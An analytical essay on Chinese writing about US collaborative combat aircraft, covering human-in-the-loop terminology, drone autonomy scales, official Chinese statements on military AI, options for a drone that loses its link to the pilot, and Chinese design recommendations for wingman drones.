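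Air Force generals use the phrase more carefully when they talk about CCA. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that they expected people to remain heavily "in the loop" for decisions on lethal force "for the foreseeable future". The generals were describing what the service expected to do, not what the directive requires. But a Chinese engineer who knew the American debate mainly from the press could easily make the reasonable mistake of concluding that Washington requires a person to approve every shot.

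Chinese and American scholars have worked on this vocabulary problem. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. According to the Tsinghua center's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays on AI in the two countries, each side has also published three reports on AI terms. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss which uses of military AI should be acceptable. Neither project is PLA doctrine, and engineers writing for missile journals would not have to follow an agreed glossary.

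### How a drone can fly itself while the pilot decides when to shoot

A single label such as "human in the loop" also obscures differences in how much control a person has over each of a drone's functions. The pilot may leave all the flying to the software but still choose every target. The Mitchell Institute's framework for autonomy, which Wang Haifeng cites, grades a drone's functions separately.

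Deptula, Penney and Olsen describe three groups of functions. "Core" covers flying the aircraft and navigating. "Mission" covers tasks such as operating sensors and releasing weapons, while "teaming" covers working with other aircraft. Each function gets a level from 1 to 5:

- **Level 1, low automation:** people control and supervise the function closely.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** people still control and supervise it, but less.
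- **Level 3, full automation:** the machine carries out the function by preset rules, and people step in only in special circumstances.
- **Level 4, semi-autonomy:** the machine uses AI and decides how to carry out an assignment, with moderate human guidance.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the machine does the same with minimal instruction and copes better with the unexpected.

The important change comes between levels 3 and 4. An automated drone carries out specific instructions using rules its engineers set in advance, while an autonomous drone is given a goal, chooses how and in what order to do its tasks, and may skip some of them. Its behavior has a logic, but the pilot can't always predict it. A higher level is therefore not always better, and for some jobs a pilot might well prefer a wingman that does exactly what its rules specify.

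The article works through the example of a "missile truck", a drone whose main job is to carry extra missiles for a crewed fighter.

| Function | What the missile truck has to do | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Handle everything from takeoff to landing without a remote operator | 3 to 5 |
| Navigating | Keep its place in the formation without hitting the ground or another aircraft | 3 to 5 |
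| Mission | Use the weapon the lead pilot chooses, at the time and against the target the pilot chooses | 1 to at least 3 |
| Teaming | Exchange data directly with the lead aircraft | At least 2 |

A missile truck could therefore be at level 4 for navigation and level 1 for its mission. The F-22 pilot might tell it to take a position several miles to the left, and the drone would work out how to get there and avoid other traffic, with the pilot on the loop. The pilot would be in the loop for the launch, choosing an AIM-120, assigning it to one enemy aircraft and ordering the drone to fire.

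This also explains why the same aircraft can look highly autonomous in one Chinese article and tightly controlled in another. For example, the operator who monitored the YFQ-44A's first flight was on the loop only for the flying.

The levels do not contain a rule about weapons release. Because sensors and weapons fall within the same group, a drone at level 3 for its mission might aim its radar automatically and still need permission to shoot. Deptula, Penney and Olsen give practical rather than legal reasons for starting low. They argue that greater mission automation would at first help the pilot too little to justify its cost and difficulty. More autonomy would offer a larger advantage once the truck became an intelligent wingman and pilots had come to trust it.

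They seem to expect firing to become more automated, but they also write that a human leader would keep the power to permit any use of weapons. The two positions are compatible if the drone does everything up to the launch and the leader then approves it. But someone who cites only one passage could present the framework as either a case for lasting human control or a plan to remove it.

Wang's citation doesn't reveal which passage mattered to Wang, or whether either did, and what Wang recommends for Chinese drones is a separate matter.

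### A Chinese scale on which the pilot's control increases

Zhang Honghong and colleagues also use five levels, but theirs grade how closely crewed and uncrewed aircraft cooperate. At level 1, the two exchange data only through a ground station. At level 2, the crewed aircraft receives the drone's data directly. It controls the drone's payload at level 3 and its flight during the mission at level 4. At level 5, it also controls the drone's launch and recovery.

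These steps closely match the levels of control in NATO standard 4586, which was meant to let one country's control station operate another's drones. The steps probably come from that standard, since Zhang Honghong and colleagues cite a Chinese introduction to it.

A higher number on the Mitchell scale means that people do less, but in this part of the Chinese review's scale it means that the crewed aircraft can do more. A level 5 drone on the Mitchell scale needs very little instruction, while at level 5 on the Chinese scale the crew working with the drone can control even its takeoff and landing. Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping's five-level scale runs in the same direction as Mitchell's. A Chinese statement that a drone has reached "level 4" is therefore almost meaningless without the name of the scale.

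Another column of the same table in the Chinese review describes what the drone can do for itself, and this autonomy increases along with the pilot's control over the drone. At level 1, the drone follows a fully structured control scheme. At level 2, it copes with uncertainty and can diagnose its own faults. At level 3, it makes decisions and replans its mission. At level 4, it coordinates with other platforms, and at level 5, it learns and organizes itself within a swarm.

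This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a pilot could have the technical means to control every part of a drone and rarely use them. The table shows what the pilot could control. It doesn't specify which decisions the pilot must make, as a rule on weapons release would have to.

Level 3 is the most relevant to weapons release because "payload" (任务载荷) can include weapons as well as cameras and jammers. But Zhang Honghong and colleagues don't separate pointing a camera from firing a missile, so the table doesn't show whether the drone needs permission to fire. In Level 5, 发射 means launching the drone, but it is also the ordinary word for launching a missile, so a careless translator could mistake control over the drone's takeoff for control over its weapons.

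The review's reference list suggests that Chinese engineers were working on human intervention well before CCA. Zhang Honghong and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Chen Jun and others on "limited intervention" in the decisions of mixed formations, and a 2018 article by Zhong Yun and others that approaches intervention through human factors engineering, the study of what people can reliably do when they work with machines. Judging by their titles, both articles are about workload, or how much a pilot can usefully decide, whereas the American directive is about how much human judgment is appropriate in the use of force. A pilot's heavy workload might therefore be a reason to hand over a decision in the Chinese discussion but a reason not to in the American one.

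### What Chinese officials say about American military AI

Official statements are more hostile to American practice than the technical papers are, but less specific. Chinese officials have said for several years that people must control weapons. In November 2023 Wu Qian, then the defense ministry's spokesperson, called for keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control forever, according to the ministry's *共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023).

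China used similar language in its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The submission says that people bear final responsibility and asks countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control. It also urges all countries, "especially major powers", not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. That appeal is obviously aimed at the United States, though the wording applies to China too.

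The most direct criticism came on March 11, 2026, when a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesperson, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. The reporter also mentioned the American use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang condemned "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and called for human control over all relevant weapon systems. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) also quotes what was probably his most widely repeated line, a warning that the dystopia in *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

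The ministry's Chinese text uses the phrase 生杀大权, the power over life and death, which is traditionally associated with rulers. It is a vivid accusation but does not describe a procedure. The reporter had asked about AI tools and the companies that supply them, not wingman drones, so the answer cannot be treated as a Chinese assessment of how a CCA fires a missile.

The Chinese formula is also about as flexible as the American one, which uses the word "appropriate". Wu Qian, the UN submission and Jiang Bin all refer to "relevant" weapons, but none of these passages defines which weapons are relevant. "Human control" could mean approving each shot, watching the drone and being able to stop it, or setting its area and time limit in advance. Jiang Bin objected to AI affecting war decisions "excessively", which implies that some influence is acceptable. An engineer could build quite different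 drones under either country's wording.

Chinese officials also did not call for militaries to give up AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on June 15, 2026, that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend.

Some official Chinese comment on American military AI concerns cyberattacks rather than firing weapons. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on March 3, 2026, answers a question about reported American plans to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses. It appeared eight days before Jiang Bin's statement, so a survey of Chinese reactions to American military AI could easily group the two together.

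Civilian scholars go into more detail than the officials. In March, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University commented on a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to let the military use its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026), Jiang argued that today's language models are too unpredictable and unstable for direct use in lethal autonomous weapons. The argument is limited to language models, which a wingman need not use to choose its targets, so it doesn't show that Jiang considers every drone autopilot unfit.

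The restriction in that dispute came from a supplier, not from Directive 3000.09. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) also examines limits on American military AI through the military's dealings with companies, including agreements with eight firms to put advanced AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Chinese readers could learn a lot about American contracts from these stories without learning what the directive requires before a drone fires.

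### A real constraint, a passing stage or a cover story?

None of the openly available Chinese texts clearly comments on the American rule requiring human control over weapons release, so it is unclear how Chinese authors read it. An author could plausibly see it as a real constraint that would stop the Air Force from using a drone that could fire by itself, as a passing stage that will end when the technology matures, or as rhetoric meant to reassure the public while the Pentagon prepares to automate the decision.

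The claim that Chinese authors see human control as a real constraint on American weapons release is unsupported. The evidence for such a constraint is mostly American. The Air Force has promised that CCA will not use weapons autonomously, and its generals expected to keep people in charge of lethal decisions. The nearest Chinese evidence is Chen Yang's sentence about Vectis firing on human command, but it reports how a company says its proposed drone would work, not a rule requiring it to work that way. Zhang Honghong and colleagues' line about Skyborg responding to commands is weaker evidence, because a drone that responds to commands may also be free to act without them.

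The engineers come closer to seeing human approval as a temporary stage. Lv and colleagues, for example, want to hand more decisions to machines. Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping rank drones on a scale from heavy dependence on people at the bottom to "full autonomy" at the top, which encourages readers to see dependence as immaturity. Jiang Tianjiao's objection to language models also concerns *current* ones, which leaves room for better models later.

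Lv and colleagues discuss teaming in general, Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping grade technology, and Jiang Tianjiao warns of humanitarian harm and an arms race and wants international red lines. None of them is writing about American permission to fire, and none predicts that Washington will let a CCA shoot without approval once the software is good enough.

The closest statement of the view that human control is a passing stage comes from three Americans, Deptula, Penney and Olsen, who tie greater mission autonomy to growing trust but still leave the final permission with a human leader. Wang, a leading Chinese designer, read related work from their institute and has probably met the argument, but that doesn't show that Wang accepts it. The view is a plausible inference about how Chinese engineers think, but there is no evidence that any of them has written this about the American rule.

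Officials and political commentators might be expected to suspect that American assurances are only rhetoric. 谭's Xinhua headline comes closest to expressing this suspicion. It says that the United States and Russia "were exposed" (被曝) weakening safety clauses in the UN talks, a verb that suggests the two governments would have preferred to keep this quiet. But the claim came from an American newspaper and also accuses Russia, and weakening an international text doesn't prove that Washington intends to break its own policy.

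Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, accuse the United States of pushing AI into its weapons and letting it spread from conventional to nuclear arms to preserve its military dominance. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, describe an American strategy of winning through new technology, backed by published documents, new organizations and more money. All four are civilian academics, and their abstracts describe something Washington is doing fairly openly. Jiang Bin likewise complained about a reported demand for unrestricted AI. Accusing the United States of recklessness is different from accusing it of deceit, and only deceit would make American human control a cover story, so that reading is also unsupported.

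A Chinese critic could support a charge of deceit by pointing to the difference between Colonel Pelini's account of American policy and what the directive allows. None of the Chinese officials or scholars quoted here does so, though it would be more damaging than a comparison with *The Terminator*. They may not have studied the directive closely, or Chinese officials may see little advantage in attacking American flexibility when their own formula, human control of "relevant" weapons, gives them much the same flexibility.

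## What do Chinese authors expect to happen when the link to the pilot fails?

Chinese specialists expect an enemy to attack the radio links between teamed fighters and drones, and some list lost communications among the unsolved problems of teaming. They write much less about what an armed drone should do with its missiles once the link is down. They usually propose moving the person controlling the drone closer to it, into the cockpit of a fighter flying nearby. Two authors in *PLA Daily* come close to proposing that the drone take over when the link fails.

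### Why an approval needs two messages

If a pilot has to approve every shot, the drone must send the pilot enough information to judge the target, and the pilot's answer must reach the drone. Without the drone's message, the pilot has no target to approve, and even with it, the pilot can't order the shot if the answer doesn't get through. If the drone's acknowledgment is lost, the pilot doesn't know whether the drone has fired and may send a second missile after the same aircraft.

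A pilot's yes or no is a very small message, even with the target's identity and proof that it came from the pilot, which a usable approval would also need. The information behind the decision is much larger. Lv and colleagues note that combining raw sensor data requires a fast, high-bandwidth link, so they consider it best suited to sensors on the same aircraft. Between a fighter and a drone, they recommend combining features that each aircraft has already extracted from its data. The aircraft could also combine only their conclusions, but this requires a more intelligent drone.

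When the link can carry less data, the pilot has to rely more on the drone's interpretation. Interference could therefore weaken human control well before it cuts the link. The pilot would still approve each shot, but might see a symbol labeled "hostile" instead of the radar data behind it.

Lv and colleagues also report a control method that keeps a group of aircraft coordinated on a single bit of bandwidth, even when engineers don't know exactly how each aircraft will respond and outside forces disturb it. The method uses dynamic quantization. In rough terms, two aircraft keep the same running estimate of, for example, the drone's altitude. The drone sends a 1 if it is above the estimate and a 0 if it is below. Both aircraft then adjust the estimate by the same step, and the steps get smaller as the estimate improves.

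This could be very useful for keeping a formation together under interference, and Lv and colleagues offer it as a basis for designing teams that fight with limited communications. But it wouldn't give a pilot the information needed to approve a shot.

### What a ten-second wait costs

In a hypothetical example, a drone and a hostile fighter are 60 kilometers apart and flying straight at each other, each at 300 meters per second. They close at 600 meters per second and would meet in 100 seconds. If the drone waits 10 seconds for approval, the gap shrinks by 6 kilometers.

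The pilot would need most of the 10 seconds to notice the request, look at the target and decide. The radio signal adds very little delay, since it crosses 60 kilometers in a fifth of a millisecond. Even if the question and the answer both went through a satellite 36,000 kilometers up, they would spend only about half a second in transit, enough time to cover 300 meters.

Pilots may also have to handle several requests at once. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the excessive burden of decisions and operations on pilots who control drones as a challenge for teaming. One of its authors works for AVIC's aircraft manufacturing company in Chengdu. If four drones needed approval at the same time and the pilot took 10 seconds on each, the last would wait 40 seconds and lose 24 kilometers.

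However, wingmen can also give pilots time. According to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an American article on the law of armed conflict, the designers of Anduril's Fury want it to give pilots extra seconds before they decide when and how to strike. Suppose the drone flies 20 kilometers ahead of the pilot and both can detect an enemy at 60 kilometers. The pilot would learn of the enemy about 33 seconds earlier than without the drone, enough for three 10-second decisions. If the link fails, the pilot loses this early warning and can no longer give the drone permission to fire.

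### Four ways to design for a lost link

Engineers have to decide before takeoff what the drone will do if it loses its link to the pilot. They have four basic options, which they can combine or vary by mission.

| Design | What the drone does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Breaks off and flies a preset route to base | The enemy removes the drone and its missiles from the fight without hitting it |
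| Continue without firing | Keeps flying its mission with its weapons locked | The team loses the drone's missiles, and its reports may not arrive |
| Fire under earlier authority | Attacks only targets the pilot selected before the link failed | The pilot can't cancel if the target turns out to be friendly |
| Decide alone | Finds and attacks new targets | Nobody checks the target, and every drone with the same software may make the same mistake |

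None of the Chinese authors discussed here compares these options for an American drone, but the PLA classification described earlier implies an answer. If a drone with a human on the loop needs a person to intervene for a kinetic strike, it should continue its preset task but hold its fire when nobody can reach it.

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone designed to decide on its own whether to fire would normally need senior review, even if it did so only after losing its link. A drone firing on authorization given before the link failed could still count as semi-autonomous.

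Returning home seems the safest response to a lost link, but the drone would have to start the return itself. The YFQ-44A's push-button return, which Chen Yang described, wouldn't help, because the button's signal has to reach the drone. The aircraft would need a separate rule to turn back after a set time without contact. It may well have one, but the push-button feature isn't evidence that it does.

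A restored link can also cause problems. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes a weapon's "permission state", the actions its software may take without fresh human input. In the article's example, a loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target, loses its datalink and correctly reduces its own permissions. The link then flickers back, and a target track becomes steady for a few seconds. If the software restored its full permissions at that point, it could carry out an attack that nobody had reconsidered. A careful design would therefore need rules for restoring permissions as well as for reducing them.

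An enemy might also get into a link without breaking it. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, warned that opponents could decipher the algorithms that control a swarm. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study for CNA (Ditter, 2025), reports that Wu recommended encrypting the algorithms and making communications more secure. None of the four designs helps if the drone accepts a false order as its pilot's.

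### What CNA found in Chinese journals

CNA's 2025 article on sixth-generation fighters reports three worries in Chinese writing about uncrewed aircraft. Swarms depend on satellites and datalinks that may not survive in wartime, and an attack on any part of the network can make the swarm less effective. Smoke, terrain and dummy targets can fool a drone's sensors. Drones may also respond poorly to situations their designers did not foresee.

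The article names no Chinese authors for these points, but Ditter, who co-wrote it, names many in the longer study, which covers Chinese writing from 2019 to 2024. The clearest support for the worry about datalinks is in a 2023 survey of ways to counter swarms, where Cheng Wenzheng, Zhang Pengfei and others write that a swarm's function is "limited or even useless" when communication is blocked (CNA's translation).

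In the longer study, Ditter illustrates the worry about sensors with smoke screens and dummy targets. He takes both from Chinese articles that recommend them as countermeasures against enemy swarms. CNA's inference is reasonable, since the same methods could fool a Chinese drone, but the Chinese authors were writing about how to defeat enemy drones and weren't expressing doubts about their own.

CNA adds that a human eye could see through such diversions. This is doubtful for a wingman team, because a fighter pilot many kilometers behind the drone would see the target mostly through the drone's sensors, and smoke hides things from people too. A person might be better than the drone, though, at noticing that a convenient target in an odd place is suspicious.

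The complaint about inflexibility in Ditter's study is harder to trace to a particular article. According to CNA, Chinese authors blame the inflexibility on inadequate autonomous technology in China, so the complaint is a judgment about Chinese drones rather than CCA.

Most of this evidence also concerns swarms rather than wingmen. In Ditter's study, the loyal wingman is one of many jobs for a swarm during an island landing, where it would cover crewed aircraft. A swarm of small drones may need constant communication between its members, while a CCA is a much larger jet with room for better sensors, computers and radios, so the same interference could affect the two quite differently.

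### Do air-defense authors see the link as an American weakness?

Chinese specialists who write about countering swarms treat communications as a target, both between the drones and their controllers and among the drones themselves. They also plan to destroy the drones, their launchers and their control stations. Ditter concludes that PLA researchers search American defense publications for weaknesses in American drones, so they are unlikely to have ignored the datalink.

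The most direct criticism of American drone control that Ditter reports comes from a 2023 article in *Weapon*, a popular military magazine sponsored by the arms manufacturer NORINCO. The article says a US Navy concept for a ship that would launch drone swarms failed because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of managing command and control from a ship. This criticism supports a favorable comparison with China, whose progress on swarms the article calls "quite encouraging." Controlling a swarm from a ship is also a different problem from a pilot controlling two wingmen.

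The air-defense engineers who study American wingmen say little about what happens when the link to the pilot fails. Zhao and colleagues forecast more resilient teams, which suggests that they don't expect a defender to be able to rely on cutting one connection. They do not call the link a weakness in their abstract. Yu and colleagues include electronic countermeasures among their scenarios for getting through an air defense, but they don't say in their abstract what happens to a drone that loses contact.

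The Chinese teaming review by Zhang Honghong and colleagues treats the weakness as one that any team must design around. It compares ways of dividing tasks between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In centralized methods, one planner assigns every task. In distributed methods, the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves, for example through an automated auction. The reviewers consider distributed methods quick, flexible and robust, but find that today's drones lack the intelligence and computing power to produce very good plans this way. Mixed methods combine the advantages of both but need a highly reliable datalink. The team therefore has to choose between a better plan that depends on the link and a cruder one that is more likely to keep working if the link fails.

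Their list of foreign projects also suggests that the Americans have long known about the problem. For the US Loyal Wingman project of 2015, the reviewers record plans to test interfaces and payload management that adapt to different communications conditions.

### Moving the control station into the air

Lv and colleagues state the problem of lost links most plainly. In discussing safety and reliability, they ask how a team can complete its mission if communications are cut or a drone breaks down, and how to ensure that AI algorithms make safe decisions. They say that research on handling unexpected events in teaming is very limited (非常欠缺), although such events are common and greatly affect combat performance.

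Their nearer-term answer is to move the drone's control station from the ground to a combat aircraft. They consider remote control from the ground poorly suited to a fast-changing battlefield and call this move an inevitable trend. Similarly, the Chongqing newspaper that covered the CCA flights says, for general readers, that the pilot commands the drone from close by because it is unrealistic, for now, to expect the drone's software to make the best decision quickly in complex combat.

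A shorter link is generally harder to disrupt than one that runs back to a distant base, and it may not need a satellite, but the drone still depends on it. In the teaming tactics that CNA describes, the fighter stays outside the reach of enemy weapons while drones go forward to jam or deceive the defenses. This protects the pilot, but the distance between the fighter and the drones makes the link more vulnerable. The uneven progress that Chen and Stewart found is a reason not to assume that the PLA has solved this problem.

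In December 2021, *PLA Daily* described how control might pass from the ground to the air in three forms of teaming. In the simplest, a rear station fully controls the drone, and the crewed aircraft only receives its data. In an intermediate form, the rear station still flies the drone, but the crewed aircraft can control its sensors and weapons once authorized. In the most advanced form, the rear station hands over command after takeoff, then monitors the drone and intervenes if necessary.

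In the intermediate form, the drone has separate links to the rear station and the fighter, so "the link" can be a misleading phrase. The newspaper does not present this arrangement as a plan for lost links, but the effect of a failure would depend on which link is lost. If the link to the fighter fails, the rear station can still bring the drone home, but the fighter pilot can't use its missiles. If the link to the rear station fails, the pilot might still control the weapons of a drone that nobody is steering. In the advanced form, the rear station could back up the pilot if it had enough information about the fight to make a good decision.

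### Does jamming push both sides toward machine decisions?

One argument is that jamming gives each side a reason to let its drones fire without permission, because a drone that needs permission cannot fire when the enemy jams its link. Once one side did so, the other would have less time to wait for its own pilots, and so more reason to do the same.

The war in Ukraine gives the argument some support. Another Modern War Institute article describes militaries jamming the control links of small drones. But a cheap drone that a person has to steer into its target is nearly useless when the link fails. A wingman can still fly, navigate, observe or act as a decoy, so its owner is under less pressure to let it shoot without the link.

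Among Chinese authors, Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping go furthest in expecting wingmen to act without human control. In a *PLA Daily* article republished on the *Global Times* website, they write that future wingmen must deal with events as flexibly as a person would, even when human control fails (人为控制失效), preset tactics stop working and navigation and timing signals are lost. They want designers to give the drone decision rules, priorities and tolerances for error in advance, and they expect it to decide quickly whether to fight.

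This comes very close to a drone that decides alone. But they do not explicitly say it may launch a missile without a person's approval, and choosing to fight could mean firing at targets someone approved earlier. They also ask for resilient communications, which would matter less if they intended the drone to do without its pilot. They are making a forecast about drones in many countries, not announcing how China will arm its own.

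Lv and colleagues expect AI to help teams handle unexpected events, including lost communications, but in the same sentence they list safe AI decisions as an unsolved problem. The Chinese authors CNA describes also see the links as fragile, but they want people and drones to work together because Chinese autonomy isn't good enough yet. So Chinese authors do treat the failure of human control as a reason to build more capable drones, but the further claim that jamming will make both sides let machines decide when to fire is an inference by readers.

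How the PLA treats its own officers might offer a clue. In a RAND study of whether the PLA will adopt mission command, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find a "fundamental tension" in PLA writing as future warfare places growing demands on human decision-makers. Mission command lets subordinates act on their commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders. A military that hesitates to give a captain this freedom might hesitate even more to give it to a drone. Alternatively, commanders might trust software to obey its limits more strictly than a captain would. The RAND study is about command among people, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

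American planners have several replies to the jamming argument. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends giving pilots fast, high-capacity links to CCAs for missions that require quick reactions, and directing the CCAs from a command center when concentrating forces matters more. In one of its examples, F-35s and their CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when commanders learn of an attack on an important support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command center sends the CCAs to protect it while the F-35s continue their mission.

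A drone that can switch controllers can take orders from another one if its pilot is shot down or out of contact. But sending CCAs hundreds of miles from their pilots would require the kind of long-distance network that the Chinese authors CNA cites consider fragile. CSIS's scenarios assume that all sides can still use space and cyberspace to support air operations despite large exchanges of attacks in both, so its analysis is a better guide to using a damaged network than to fighting without one.

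Flight tests have shown that some of the connections work. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a flight in which an American F-22 commanded an MQ-20 drone over datalinks built to open standards. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of coordination between several autonomous systems, a capability the US Navy wants for operations in contested environments. Successful tests over a working link are necessary, but they don't show how well the aircraft would fight together if an enemy were trying to break the link.

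The other main reply is to delegate tasks before the link fails. CSIS wants drones to show initiative within the limits of the mission and the commander's intent. This is a partial concession to the argument from jamming, because such a drone resembles the PLA's category of "human outside the loop." The size of the concession depends on whether the delegated tasks include choosing targets.

Approving a particular target in advance concedes less. In the earlier example, suppose the pilot selects the hostile fighter at 60 kilometers and authorizes the drone to fire for the next 60 seconds. If the link fails after 10 seconds, the drone can still fire until the gap has closed to 24 kilometers, then must hold its fire. A shorter limit would make jamming more effective, while a longer one would give the drone more time to mistake another aircraft for the target when the pilot could not call off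 the shot.

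## Which American choices do Chinese authors want to copy, and which to reject?

Chinese authors seldom recommend copying or rejecting a particular feature of CCA. They give advice about Chinese drones, leaving outsiders to compare it with American practice. They want a wingman to perform more like a crewed fighter than the American emphasis on low cost implies. Their advice on who should lead a formation and how much the software should do is close to what the US Air Force is already trying.

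Advice in Chinese technical articles usually appears under the heading 启示 (lessons) or 建议 (recommendations), and much of it concerns swarms. In *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, Zhang Anping and Dong Hao (2025) cite a 2017 article on American swarm projects, whose English title contains the word "enlightenment", and a 2022 article on the lessons of foreign swarms. They also analyze the costs of several low-cost American drones and then give their own advice.

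Explicit advice on mixed teams is harder to find in the open literature. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong (2023), of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, give the fullest advice in a *PLA Daily* article on finding the right balance in crewed-uncrewed teaming. Cui, Jiang and Liu (2024), three engineers at AVIC's flight-control institute in Xi'an, offer shorter suggestions in *Several opinions on promoting the intelligent control*.

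Most of these authors do not name the American practice that their advice bears on, so the first column below is an outsider's comparison.

| American practice | Advice to China | Who gives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wingmen much cheaper than fighters | Bring drones close to crewed aircraft in speed, altitude and maneuver | Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong | Mismatched aircraft can't form a tight formation |
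| Let a fighter pilot direct the drones | Do so where it helps, but hand over no more control than the task needs | Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong | Extra control means extra work |
| Keep people in charge of lethal decisions | Let software do the fast, repetitive work while the commander confirms key events | Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong | The commander is overloaded |
| Develop autonomy software for drones | Improve both the pilot's decision aids and the drone's own decisions | Cui and colleagues | A mixed force did better than drones alone in simulation |
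| Build low-cost drones in quantity | Build folding-wing drones of more than 150 kilograms for swarms | Zhang and Dong | Swarms need long range and quick launches |

### Why a wingman should fly like a fighter

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong argue that aircraft in a formation can fight together only if they can move together, and that most drones are still too weak for a fast, hard-fought battle. Uncrewed systems have also developed separately, with technical standards that make them hard to combine with crewed aircraft of the same type.

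They therefore want drones to keep their advantages in range and endurance while nearly matching crewed aircraft in speed, altitude and the loads they can withstand in a turn. They also want the drone to have weapons good enough to make it a strong partner and an extension of the pilot's "arm".

A wingman that has to stay just below the speed of sound falls behind an F-22 flying supersonic. If the F-22 flies at one and a half times the speed of sound, about 440 meters per second at high altitude, and the drone flies at 280, the drone is 48 kilometers behind after five minutes. The pilot can slow down or send the drone ahead before the fight, but either way the plan has to allow for the drone's lower speed.

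Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong do not mention CCA, and they published a year before the Air Force chose the program's two builders, so it would be too strong to say they reject it. The American YFQ-44A also meets part of their requirement, since it can reach 50,000 feet. Zhan and colleagues go further than Zhao and Lü and ask for a drone that could turn harder than any pilot could withstand.

The December 2021 *PLA Daily* article on three forms of teaming is more selective about performance. It calls for drones that match crewed aircraft in flight performance and weapons only in the most advanced form, where the two fly as one formation. In the simplest form, the pilot only receives pictures and data, so a slow reconnaissance drone with a suitable radio link would be enough. The newspaper expects all three forms to coexist for a long time, which would leave room for cheaper aircraft.

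### Yang Wei's argument that intelligence would be "king"

In June 2020, before the first Skyborg flight, J-20 chief designer Yang Wei published *Development of future fighters* (Yang, 2020), which raised the idea that a fighter's software might matter more than its airframe. The paper appeared in the journal that later published Wang Haifeng's article.

According to *Global Times*, Yang based the argument on the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. When "maneuver was king", the pilot who could turn and accelerate best got through the cycle first. Medium-range missiles then moved most fighting beyond visual range. Yang gave the example of Turkey's F-4E, an old aircraft that could defeat aircraft of the Su-27's generation at long range after being fitted with a new radar and cockpit.

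Information becomes "king" in this second period, and a fighter needs to gather it and deny it to the enemy. Artificial intelligence then opens a third period, in which the advantage goes to the side whose machines help it understand and decide faster. The engineers who reported China's drone dogfight in 2023 used the word "king" for AI.

Yang also discussed how a fighter's autonomy relates to human-machine teamwork, and how crewed aircraft relate to uncrewed ones. But *Global Times* found that the article drew no definite conclusions about future fighters and did not discuss Chinese aircraft. The article offers a way of thinking about air combat more than it makes recommendations.

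The newspaper itself concluded that maneuverability, aerodynamic shape and engines may become less important. This can be reconciled with the demand for drones that fly like fighters, because a wingman has to keep up with its leader even if neither wins fights by out-turning an opponent.

Yang's reference list, unlike Wang's, includes the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. Yang, a leading Chinese fighter designer, therefore knew of the policy by 2020. The directive comes just before a paper on how to measure a drone's autonomy. Chinese journals generally number references in order of citation, so Yang probably cited the directive while discussing what autonomy means. Yang could have used it for its definitions, to describe American limits, or for some other purpose.

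The list ends with four items on how the Pentagon can buy weapons faster. They include a news report on a plan to field a new fighter within five years and the Pentagon's instruction on "middle tier" acquisition, a quicker route for prototypes and early production. Yang evidently thought American purchasing methods were worth studying, but the titles alone don't show whether Yang advised China to adopt them.

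### Wang Haifeng's three design questions

Wang wrote about the drone half of Yang's subject in 2024. Wang cites Yang's article and shares seven other references with it. Six of those are American, including the Air Force's plan for air superiority in 2030 and its annex on artificial intelligence.

Wang submitted the article on February 20, 2024, and the journal accepted it nine days later, almost two months before the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril for CCA. Wang could therefore assess American concepts and proposals, but not the aircraft that the Air Force later ordered.

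Wang writes in the abstract that high-performance collaborative drones differ markedly from traditional ones in how forces use them, what missions they can perform and what technology they need. He reviews the history of military drones through the changing relationship between people and machines, then derives new requirements from great-power competition. He also sets out the capabilities and key technologies, discusses three pairs of design goals and makes recommendations, though the abstract gives only the subjects of those recommendations.

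The references begin with works on earlier drones, such as the Chinese Wing Loong, followed by American studies of autonomy and human-machine teams. That order fits a history in which operators first control drones from a distance and later work alongside them. It also fits many versions of that history, including ones in which people end up with a smaller role.

Wang joins each pair of design goals with 与 ("and"). Translating it as "or" would make the goals sound like opposites to choose between, when Wang may be looking for a balance. A few simplified examples can show the difficulty in each pair.

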